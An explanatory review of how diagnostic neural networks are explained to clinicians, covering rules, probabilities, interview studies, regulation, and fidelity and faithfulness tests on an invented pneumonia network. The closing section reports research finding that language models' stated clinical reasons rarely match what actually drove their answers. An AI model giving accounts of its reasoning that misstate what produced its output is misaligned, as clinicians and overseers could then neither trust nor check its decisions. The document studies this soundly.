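# Explaining neural network diagnoses to clinicians: what rules and probabilities offer and what they cannot guarantee

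## Diagnostic networks and the kinds of explanation offered for them

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes a patient's data, such as an X-ray image or a list of symptoms and test results, and outputs a score for each possible diagnosis. Many are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts using past cases. Hospitals already have many medical AI products to choose from. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the 1,357 products the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed onto the market by December 2025 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total above 1,600 in September 2026, with more in radiology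 than in any other field.

A diagnostic network typically gives the clinician a label and a number, but not the kind of reasons a colleague might give, such as a shadow in the lower left lobe or a fever that started on Tuesday. Two common remedies are rules, which specify which findings lead the network to output a particular diagnosis, and probabilities, which indicate how likely the diagnosis is and how close the case came to a different one. Either can describe the network accurately and still leave the clinician without good grounds for treating the patient.

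### From an X-ray to a label

CheXNet, a network for reading chest X-rays, is old for the field, but its last steps are typical. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) first shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and every pixel enters the network as a number. The numbers then pass through 121 layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier layers. Simple nonlinear steps between the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero, keep the layers from reducing to a single weighted sum. The last layer produces one number, the score z, which can be positive or negative and of any size.

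The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of -2 becomes 0.12. The designers read p as the probability of pneumonia. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the label is "pneumonia" and below which it is "no pneumonia". A second version of CheXNet has 14 outputs, one for each of 14 chest conditions. Each output has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not add up to 1, and several can be high for the same patient.

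The weights come from training. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, with diagnoses that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, and used most of them to train the network. Training compares p with the recorded diagnosis and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Because pneumonia is rare in the collection, they counted errors on pneumonia images N/P times as much as errors on other images, where P and N are the numbers of images with and without pneumonia. As a result, a perfectly trained network of this kind would give p = 0.5 to an image whose chance of pneumonia is exactly average for the training data, however rare the disease. A number between 0 and 1 is therefore not automatically a frequency, and its calibration, meaning how well it agrees with the actual frequency, needs to be checked separately.

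After training, the weights determine everything the network will do, but a clinician would learn nothing from reading them. This is partly because there are "sometimes millions" of them to interpret (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*). A shorter list would hardly help, because nearly all the weights in a deep network connect one unnamed unit to another, whereas each weight in an ordinary clinical risk score belongs to a named finding, so anyone can see how much a fever adds. The effect of a network weight on the output also depends on the other weights along the path and on the image. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the printed table of weights but leaves every output the same.

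### Kinds of explanation

Explanations can be built in or post hoc. A built-in explanation (also called "intrinsic" or "inherent") is part of the model's own computation, as in a short decision tree that a doctor can follow. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. Networks can have built-in explanations too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that first predict features a pathologist would recognise, such as dead tissue, and then derive the diagnosis from those features. Pathology still has few examples of built-in explanations, and most explanations there are post hoc.

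Amann and colleagues expect built-in explanations to be more accurate than post hoc ones, which only approximate what the model does. But in their view, models with built-in explanations are mostly traditional ones, such as logistic regression, which perform worse on many tasks. They also report the opposing view of Rudin and colleagues, who attribute this trade-off to poor modelling. The dispute makes little practical difference to a hospital that has already bought a closed product, because it cannot rebuild the model and may have no access to the weights. It is left with post hoc methods that need only inputs and outputs, which Innani and colleagues recommend for vendors' closed systems.

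The second difference is scope. A local explanation covers the model's output for one patient, while a global explanation covers its behaviour over all patients. Amann and colleagues compare this with a laboratory test, where doctors know which chemical reactions produce the results in general but cannot explain any individual result. For a diagnostic network, a ranking of the inputs by overall importance would be a global explanation, and a list of the findings that mattered for one patient would be a local one. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes GLocalX, a method that merges many local explanations into a global one.

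Explanations also take different forms. An attribution scores how much each input contributes to the output. CheXNet's heatmap, which marks the regions of the X-ray that count most towards the diagnosis, is an attribution shown as an image. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's data that would produce a different output. According to *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), the standard formulation uses the closest such version. An explanation by example shows an earlier, similar case beside the patient's own. A rule states conditions under which the model gives a particular output, either for cases like the patient's or, through rule extraction, for the whole network.

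### From rule traces to networks without them

The first well-known diagnostic programs had built-in explanations because they consisted of rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed from 1972, named the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and recommended drugs. It held about 500 rules, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints one of them in full. It concludes that an organism is Neisseria if it is round and Gram-negative (a classification based on how it takes up a dye). The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, a measure of how strongly the experts believed its conclusion.

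A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY whenever the program asked for information. In one consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays Rule 037, which applies because the organism is known to be a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 again) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the rule that needs this conclusion to identify the organism. The command HOW traced a conclusion back to its grounds, sometimes ending at the doctor's own answer to an earlier question. MYCIN recorded every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded, so these traces showed the actual computation, not an approximation of it.

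Even so, a trace could leave a reader unsatisfied. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN had no record of that reason and could only display the rule. The certainty factors were also hard to interpret, since in causal rules they combined the likelihood of a cause with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. MYCIN often asked one question before another just because of the order in which somebody had entered the rules. Clancey adds that physicians who believed and followed such rules very often could not justify them either.

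González-Alday, García-Cuesta and colleagues recount in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2023) that rule-based programs lost ground because experts' knowledge was slow to collect and update. Networks learned from patient records instead, but they had no rules to trace. In *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (1990), William Baxt trained a network on half of a group of 356 emergency patients with chest pain and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 92% of the test patients who had suffered a heart attack and 96% of those who had not.

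Baxt (1994), in *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction Bases*, found that some inputs typically affected the network's diagnosis in one of two quite different ways, depending on the patient's other data. Several of the associations between inputs and diagnosis differed from what doctors knew about predicting heart attacks. These differences might have been discoveries or quirks of a small dataset, and the network's accuracy alone could not show which.

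Doctors noticed early that neural networks do not explain their diagnoses. *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) quotes press coverage of a 1991 study by Baxt. In that coverage, two commentators, Guerriere and Detsky, concede that many doctors may hesitate to trust a "black box", but reply that doctors already rely on experts whose intuitive diagnoses nobody can spell out. The reply has some force, although doctors can at least ask an expert a follow-up question. Interest in neural networks still grew. Dybowski's *Neural Computation in Medicine* reports 2 articles on them in the medical database Medline for 1990 and 473 for 1998. A book on clinical networks, with an introduction by Dybowski and Gant, soon covered both remedies in consecutive chapters, the first reviewing ways to extract rules from trained networks and the second dealing with confidence and prediction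 intervals.

### An invented pneumonia network

With a very small example, readers can check explanations by hand. The network, patients and figures below are all fictitious and provide no evidence about real pneumonia.

The network has three inputs, each 0 or 1: an opacity on the chest X-ray (O), a raised blood marker of inflammation (M) and fever (F). Its score is

z = 2O + 1.5M + F - 2.75

and its probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(-z)). The output is "pneumonia" when p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. Without an opacity the highest possible score is 1.5 + 1 - 2.75 = -0.25, so the output is never "pneumonia". With an opacity the score starts at -0.75, and either the marker or the fever is enough to lift it above zero. The network's decisions therefore amount to "O and (M or F)".

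The table gives the results for 1,000 patients. The column "truly ill" holds the number in each group who do have pneumonia.

| O | M | F | Patients | p | Truly ill | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 160 | 0.85 | 136 | pneumonia |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.68 | 41 | pneumonia |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.56 | 56 | pneumonia |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 0.44 | 35 | no pneumonia |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.32 | 13 | no pneumonia |
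| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.22 | 22 | no pneumonia |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 160 | 0.15 | 24 | no pneumonia |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.06 | 18 | no pneumonia |

Of the 1,000 patients, 345 have pneumonia. The network outputs "pneumonia" for 320 patients, 233 of whom have it, and misses the other 112 cases. In every row, p equals the share of patients who have pneumonia, up to rounding. The example was built to have this property, and a real network may well lack it.

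This is the simplest possible neural network, a single unit with no hidden layers, and it is mathematically equivalent to logistic regression. Its weights show that fever always adds 1 to the score, but a finding's effect on the diagnosis still depends on the patient's other findings. Fever changes the diagnosis only for patients who have an opacity and a normal blood marker. For everyone else, it changes only the probability. In a network with more layers, fever could raise one patient's score and lower another's.

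Suppose a patient has an opacity, a fever and a normal marker. An attribution, measured from a patient with no findings, would assign 2 points to the opacity, 1 to the fever and none to the marker. A counterfactual explanation would be the same patient without the fever, for whom p falls to 0.32 and the output changes. An explanation by example could show any of the 99 other patients with the same three values. A rule would be "if there is an opacity and a fever, the output is pneumonia". All four describe the network correctly, but 44 of the 100 patients with these values do not have pneumonia.

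## What clinicians need an explanation to do

A doctor might find none of the four explanations of the invented pneumonia patient useful, even though all of them are accurate. Several research groups have asked clinicians what they want from an explanation, using small interview and design studies, mostly in intensive care, emergency medicine or cardiology. These studies record what clinicians say they need, which may differ from what would improve their decisions.

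### Early interviews in Toronto and the Netherlands

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from emergency medicine. Half were still in training. The interviewers described to each a hypothetical tool that had just given an unexpected result. In the intensive care scenario, the tool warned that a patient was minutes from cardiac arrest when nobody had suspected it. In the emergency scenario, it ranked a patient who looked well as high-risk.

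The clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's data had driven the output, especially when it differed from their own judgment. They also saw an explanation as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They did not expect a perfect model, and could accept errors if they knew the reason, such as a gap in the patient's history. They regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and suggested holding back alerts with low certainty. Many worried about alarm fatigue, the annoyance that builds up when they have to keep responding to software.

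Time limited which explanations the participants could use. Seeing similar past patients might help a doctor work out a diagnosis, but it did not appeal to people in intensive care or emergency medicine. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation matters less if it informs clinicians about the model but does not affect their work. For example, age may weigh heavily in a prediction, but highlighting it is useless if the possible follow-ups are the same at all ages. All ten participants already knew something about machine learning tools, and none had used the tools in the scenarios.

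For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from a wider range of fields, including general practice, oncology, radiology and surgery. The interviews lasted about half an hour and used a toy example to present an attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a model made of short, weighted rules. Most participants preferred the attribution because they could read it at a glance, but its simplicity made some of them suspicious. One asked, "is it really then that simple?" Another objected that a counterfactual explanation draws attention away from the actual patient and towards a hypothetical one.

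Participants had mixed views of the rules. They told Röber and colleagues that knowing the decision mechanism made a prediction more believable and gave them a sense of control. Two of the ten who discussed the methods warned that a long list of rules might be too complicated to use on the spot. About half brought up the model's background without being asked, including its training data and how its developers had validated it. Participants also wanted to see how certain the model was. One raised the problem of how to feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought", which no display can solve.

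### Ventilator software and the rejected rule display

The rules in the Dutch study were the model itself. For a neural network, rules would usually only approximate the model, and physicians reacted very differently to a display of that kind. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, designed screens for software that would recommend ventilator settings in intensive care, such as the amount of air per breath. Its users would also have to decide whether to follow an opaque model, though the software does not make diagnoses.

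In an earlier questionnaire, the team had presented 17 kinds of explanation to future users, who selected five. They wanted two beside the recommendation. One was the certainty of the output, which the designers drew as a traffic light with a percentage and a label. The other was an outlier warning, which names any highly unusual input value. A second screen, one click away, showed the other three, which were a list of the inputs available to the software, an attribution, and a simplified rule in the form of an if-then sentence or a decision tree.

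The team then held two group sessions at a German university hospital, one with four resident physicians and one with four intensive care nurses. Keeping the groups apart reduced the risk that the physicians would influence the nurses. In each session, participants looked at a screen in silence, discussed it and answered questions that tested their understanding. They then rated the second-screen explanations for clarity, visual appeal and suitability for everyday clinical work. Both groups liked having certainty and outlier warnings beside the recommendation. The physicians suggested renaming the outlier warning "input warning", because to a clinician an outlier could mean an abnormal test result.

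All four physicians rated the rule display unsuitable for clinical practice and asked the team to leave it out, although three rated it easy to understand and visually appealing. The fourth did not answer those questions. The physicians argued that the display would make the model look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff could unknowingly learn incorrect or unvalidated medical rules from it. In written comments, three warned of a false sense of security. Jung and colleagues then dropped the display from the nurses' session, so the nurses' view of it is unknown.

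Part of this objection applies only to approximate rules, which can mislead a user about what the software will do. A rule proven to describe the model would avoid that problem, but staff could still mistake a fact about the software for a fact about medicine. For example, the invented network always follows its rule about opacity and fever, but 68 of the 260 patients the rule covers do not have pneumonia.

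The sessions also had limits. The screens were mock-ups with no working model behind them, and a language model had generated the patient data. The physicians therefore judged a format and never saw a rule lead to a good or bad decision. All four had taken part in earlier stages of the project.

### Heart failure and the narrow anchor

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) used a working model and a real patient case to interview 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany about a planned early-warning system for decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure. The model estimates the risk of decompensation from seven blood values. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and not a neural network, but clinicians cannot follow how it reaches its estimates either. The researchers built it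 to produce realistic explanations. They developed and tested it on only 173 sets of results and consider it unfit for clinical use.

Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction, after brief guidance on how to read them. The first was a bar chart of an attribution from SHAP, a common method. The second was a table of three counterfactual explanations. The third was an anchor, a rule for one patient under which the model's output stays the same with high estimated probability. This anchor set conditions on two blood values and gave the resulting risk as 67% to 100%. The order of the three varied between interviews, which lasted 27 to 43 minutes.

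Participants found the anchor fast and clear. One cardiologist said it was "just three lines" and needed no explanation. Eleven of the 15 said something positive about its usefulness, and some could imagine it in a letter to a general practitioner or in a specialty they did not know well. But ten found a rule with two blood values too simple to add much. The internist already knew what the rule stated and said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." Four criticised the wide risk range, one because it did not help in deciding which patient to see first.

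In the final ranking, ten participants put the anchor last and two put it first. Twelve put SHAP first. Several liked how quickly they could read a bar chart, and ten said that it matched their clinical experience.

The invented network's rule about opacity and fever has the same weakness as this anchor. It covers 160 patients with p = 0.85 and 100 with p = 0.56, and reads the same for both groups. An anchor deliberately leaves out every finding that isn't needed to keep the output the same, so a cardiologist who wants the full set of blood values needs a different kind of explanation. The range is wide because the system sorts risks into three broad bands. Narrower bands would help with priorities, but an anchor would probably need more conditions to keep a patient within one. Haas and colleagues showed each participant only one anchor, so a more surprising or more detailed one might have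 done better.

The counterfactual explanations came second. Some participants thought they pointed towards treatments, but others found this dangerous. One cardiologist said that a sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life, and feared that a table showing lower risk with higher haemoglobin might prompt an unnecessary blood transfusion. Six participants misread the three hypothetical cases as measurements of one patient over time. Eight of the 15 wanted to combine several kinds of explanation, and one suggested showing SHAP first with the counterfactual explanations a click away.

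### Nurses, physicians and experience

The ventilator study gives the clearest comparison between nurses and physicians. Both groups understood the screens but disagreed about how much detail is appropriate for daily work.

| Part of the display | Four physicians | Four nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier warning | Exact value unimportant; display a message even when there is no warning | Exact value important; leave the space empty when there is no warning |
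| List of available inputs | Chose the fullest version, with values and times of measurement | Chose the shortest version, with ticks and crosses |
| Attribution | Mostly rated it suitable for clinical work | Tended to rate it unsuitable |
| Second screen as a whole | Useful | Doubted that they would use it |

The nurses also wanted to acknowledge warnings and correct wrong input values themselves. Jung and colleagues suggest that nurses adjust ventilators quickly at the bedside, while physicians fit the explanation into a broader assessment of the patient. That is plausible, but the nurses had also worked in intensive care for at least nine years, whereas the physicians were still residents and already knew the project. Eight participants are too few to separate the effect of profession from that of experience or familiarity with the project.

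For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Only two of the 14 said that junior staff would benefit more from explanations, while senior staff would mainly look at them when the software disagreed with their own view. Ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. Seven asked for short, optional explanations, and six for some indication of certainty or possible bias.

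Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two correct alerts about deteriorating patients. For each alert, two explanation methods gave different accounts of the factors behind it. This did not trouble most participants, who would examine the patient anyway. That makes sense when the alert is right, but the exercise contained no false alerts, so it could not show whether an explanation would have helped anyone spot one.

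The five studies recruited 58 clinicians in total, largely through professional contacts, so people with a particular interest in AI may well be overrepresented. The finding that clinicians ask for certainty and brevity is fairly solid because it recurs across countries and specialties, but the differences between nurses and physicians are much less certain.

### What regulators require

Under US law, whether clinicians can check a recommendation also helps to determine whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to fall outside device regulation. The fourth requires the developer to intend that health professionals be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

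To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended patients and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should identify problems with the individual patient's data, such as missing or corrupted values. The FDA adds that seeing how the software's logic applied to the patient will help the clinician, and it warns against information overload. Developers have long found the criterion difficult. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says the disclosure demands in the 2022 version seemed "virtually impossible to meet".

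The guidance is not binding, and the fourth criterion is a condition for an exemption, not a general duty to explain. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so a network like CheXNet remains a device however good its explanations are. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Because its warnings are urgent, the cardiac arrest alarm in the Toronto interviews would not qualify for the exemption. Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values is more likely to qualify if the decision is not urgent.

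The European Union's AI Act instead sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that these include AI-enabled medical devices, which some in the industry had doubted. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including the ability to disregard or override its output. Neither article prescribes a particular form of explanation, such as rules or probabilities.

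These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The deadline for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' report on the provisional agreement. The final duties may also change, because the regulation allows the European Commission to limit the Act's requirements where existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

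### Five tests for an explanation

The interviews and the legal texts suggest five practical tests. Agreement with the clinician's own thinking is not one of them, although clinicians often want it and 12 of the 14 Australian participants linked it to trust. An explanation can match a doctor's expectations when the diagnosis is wrong, and it may then make the error harder to notice.

The invented patient with an opacity, a fever and a normal blood marker illustrates each test. The network outputs "pneumonia" for this patient, with p = 0.56.

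1. Does the explanation show when to distrust the output? This is the purpose of certainty scores and outlier warnings. The rule about opacity and fever fails, because it reads the same whether p is 0.56 or 0.85. The number 0.56 does better, since it is close to the threshold of 0.5. A certainty score passes only if the model really is wrong more often when the score is low.

2. Can the clinician check it against the patient? A doctor can take the temperature again or look at the X-ray, so the conditions of the rule pass. The attribution's "2 points for the opacity" is harder to check, because nothing about the patient corresponds to the 2. Checking the inputs can reveal a faulty thermometer, but it cannot establish that the network weighs fever correctly.

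3. Can the clinician read it in the time available? A rule with two conditions passes almost anywhere. A list of 50 rules might suit an audit or a research meeting but not a ward round. The answer depends on the setting as well as on the explanation, and a second screen that a nurse never opens has failed for that nurse.

4. Does it separate rival diagnoses? The interviews offer the least support for this test, since none of the prototypes had to choose between diseases. It rests mainly on a remark by an Australian nurse, who saw more need for explanation when pneumonia "might be confused" with COPD, a chronic lung disease. A blood clot in the lung can also cause an opacity and a fever. The rule contains nothing that would help a doctor to tell the clot from pneumonia.

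5. Does it bear on the next step? One physician in the ventilator study asked of the attribution, "Which consequences should be drawn?" The counterfactual explanation for the invented patient invites a bad answer. Removing the fever changes the output, but a drug that lowers the temperature would do the same without treating any infection. A counterfactual explanation based on the blood marker would be more useful. A raised marker would lift p to 0.85, which gives the doctor a reason to consider repeating that test.

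## Fidelity, plausibility and correctness

An explanation could do well on most of these five tests and still misdescribe the network. The usual measure of how well it describes the network is fidelity, the share of cases in which an explanation and the model it describes give the same output. For N patients,

fidelity = (number of patients for whom E(x) = f(x)) / N

where x is a patient's data, f(x) is the network's output and E(x) is the output that the explanation implies. The true diagnosis appears nowhere in the formula, so fidelity differs from correctness. It also differs from plausibility, which is how far an explanation agrees with what clinicians find medically sensible, and from stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

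### Four summaries of the invented network

The invented pneumonia network outputs "pneumonia" when a patient has an opacity and at least one of the other two findings. The table compares four summaries of the network over the same 1,000 patients.

| Summary | Same output as the network (fidelity) | Right about pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Never pneumonia | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Pneumonia if at least two findings are present, otherwise not | 92.0% | 79.1% |
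| Pneumonia if there is an opacity, otherwise not | 96.0% | 78.7% |
| Pneumonia if there is an opacity and either a raised marker or a fever, otherwise not | 100% | 80.1% |

"Never pneumonia" has 68% fidelity only because the network outputs "no pneumonia" for 680 patients. If a network detected a disease in one patient in 100, the same useless summary would have 99% fidelity. The next two rows show that fidelity and correctness can rank summaries in opposite orders. The opacity summary agrees with the network more often, but the two-findings summary is right about four more patients. The last summary matches the network on every patient, so it is also wrong about the 199 patients the network gets wrong.

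The opacity summary disagrees with the network on 4% of patients, the 40 who have only an opacity. The network outputs "no pneumonia" for all of them, while the summary implies "pneumonia". The summary's 96% agreement with the network therefore doesn't help a doctor treating one of these patients. For 13 of the 40, the summary happens to give the right diagnosis, although it misdescribes the network.

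Fidelity also depends on who the patients are. In a clinic for people with old lung scars, half the patients might have an opacity alone, and the same summary's fidelity would drop to 50%. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, therefore advise checking explanations again in each new setting. When they split a standard dataset into two populations, a different explanation method scored best on each.

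*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) examined simple models that imitate a black box and found that their fidelity for a subgroup of people could differ from the average by as much as 13.5%. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, so a hospital would have to measure fidelity for each group.

An average fidelity score can be misleading even when the explanation is for a single patient. Some local methods create many altered versions of the patient's data and fit a simple model to the network's outputs for them. In the experiments of *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the altered versions lay some distance from the original case, and the simple model agreed with its target better there than close by. Its average score therefore overstated how well it agreed with its target near the original case.

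### The same outputs for different reasons

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model's output depended on, which is usually what a clinician wants to know. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, which hides this difference. Fidelity covers only the first of the three conditions that *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) sets for an ideal set of rules: it should make the same decisions as the model, use the same inputs and rank them in the same order of importance.

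Suppose that in one hospital's records, the X-rays that show an opacity are exactly those taken on a portable machine, which prints a letter in the corner. A network could learn to diagnose pneumonia from the letter alone. The summary "pneumonia if there is an opacity, otherwise not" would then have 100% fidelity on those records and sound sensible to any doctor, even though the network did not use the opacity. The mistake would show only when the hospital started using the portable machine for patients without an opacity.

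Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that perfect fidelity can mislead in this way when two inputs always go together. They also tested the effect on people, using bail decisions. Their model relied on race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They then searched for rules that imitated the model but cited previous jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. These rules matched the model in 98.2% of test cases.

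Of the law students who saw the actual model, 9.1% trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the misleading rules. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is too large to explain by chance. Because Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately looked for misleading rules, the experiment shows that such rules can exist and persuade people, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary methods produce them.

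### Sensible reasons and real ones

A faithful explanation can look wrong because the network relies on the wrong evidence. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses networks that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain. A radiologist would find this explanation implausible, and would learn from it that the network may miss untreated patients.

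A network can make a correct diagnosis while relying on features other than the disease. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) shows an X-ray that a network correctly labelled as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The counterfactual image, a version altered to change the network's diagnosis, differed from the original mainly around the patient's medical devices, which were common among the training images with that label.

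For images, researchers often measure plausibility as the overlap between a heatmap and the area an expert has marked. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from FDA scientists, recommends testing stability first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and dropping methods that fail along the way. That order is risky because a method that faithfully exposed a network's reliance on chest drains would fail the plausibility test and never be tested for faithfulness. The proposal itself describes a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background and is faithful to a flawed network.

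Experts may also give sensible reasons that a network does not need. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, used pathology reports in which specialists had highlighted the words that justified the recorded cancer site. The highlighted words made up about 4% of the text. A network trained on full reports identified the correct site for 88.5% of test reports, and one trained on reports without the highlighted words did so for 88.1%. The second network may have learned to use other clues, so this does not prove that the first ignored the highlighted words. But a doctor could not safely assume that the first network relied on them.

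An explanation can also be faithful and plausible when the diagnosis is wrong. "Opacity and fever" is such an explanation for the invented patients who have both findings but no pneumonia.

### Stability

Lago and colleagues, who call stability "consistency", tested two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heatmaps, though the network's accuracy held steady. A radiologist could reasonably distrust a heatmap that changes with the patient's position.

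But stability does not guarantee faithfulness. A heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the network. Instability is also not always a defect of the explanation. Suppose the invented network's threshold for fever is 38.0°C. For a patient with an opacity and a normal marker, the output changes from "no pneumonia" at 37.9°C to "pneumonia" at 38.0°C, so a faithful explanation has to change too.

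### Testing faithfulness without knowing the true reasons

Nobody has a list of a real network's reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore change the input and watch what happens to the output. In a deletion test, they remove the findings that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the network's probability p falls. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = p(all findings) - p(all findings except those cited)

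sufficiency = p(all findings) - p(only the findings cited)

High comprehensiveness suggests that the network's prediction depended on the cited findings. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because a low score means that the cited findings were enough by themselves to support the prediction.

For the invented patient with an opacity, a fever and a normal marker, p is 0.56. An explanation that cites only the opacity has a comprehensiveness of 0.56 - 0.15 = 0.41 and a sufficiency of 0.56 - 0.32 = 0.24. One that cites only the fever has a comprehensiveness of 0.24 and a sufficiency of 0.41. The opacity scores better on both measures, and it does have the larger weight.

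Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not always agree. Suppose a network outputs "pneumonia" for an opacity with a fever, and also for a cough with a raised marker, and a patient has all four findings. The explanation "opacity and fever" does well on sufficiency, since those two findings are enough for the diagnosis, but badly on comprehensiveness, since the network would still output "pneumonia" if they were removed. The explanation "opacity and cough" does well on comprehensiveness, since removing those findings changes the output, but badly on sufficiency, since they are not enough for the diagnosis on their own.

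Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can each rank the faithfulness of two explanations differently from the others. They argue that a list of important findings could mean "these were enough" or "these were needed", so the right test depends on how people will use the explanation. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are still useful in practice. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them because an earlier comparison with four alternatives found that they favour more faithful explanations and need little computation.

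All deletion tests assume that the network responds normally to the altered input. An X-ray with a black square over one lung is unlike anything in the training data, so p may fall because of the square itself. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), a study of networks for cars, warns of this problem. It also found that deletion scores depend on how confident the network was before the deletion. Scores from two hospitals are therefore hard to compare if the network is more confident at one of them.

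Tests that delete one finding at a time also rely on the assumption that no other finding can take its place. The invented network outputs "pneumonia" for a patient with all three findings. Deleting only the fever or only the marker does not change the output, but deleting both does. Single deletions would therefore suggest that neither finding matters.

Other tests check the explanation method rather than a single explanation. Lago and colleagues describe a test that replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot reflect anything the network learned. Another test applies the method to a model simple enough that the reasons for its outputs are known. Passing either test makes the method more credible but does not show that its explanation of the network's output for a particular patient is correct.

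Dasgupta and colleagues measure faithfulness by how often cases with the same explanation also get the same output, which requires explanations to recur. They prove that if every case gets a different explanation, no finite sample of outputs and explanations is always enough to distinguish a perfectly faithful method from a poor one. A very detailed explanation may therefore be harder to verify than a short rule.

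### Reasons written by language models

Language models, which are networks that generate text, can answer a clinical question and fluently explain their reasons. The explanation can read like a MYCIN trace, but a MYCIN trace recorded the rules the program had applied, while a language model's explanation is more output from the same network. Testing is needed to establish whether the stated reasons match what determined the answer.

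In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to choose an answer and list the main clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then deleted the cited concepts from the question one at a time, asked the question again after each deletion, and counted a concept as a real cause if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this standard, with model scores ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The share was 19.2% for symptoms and 31.8% for anatomical findings.

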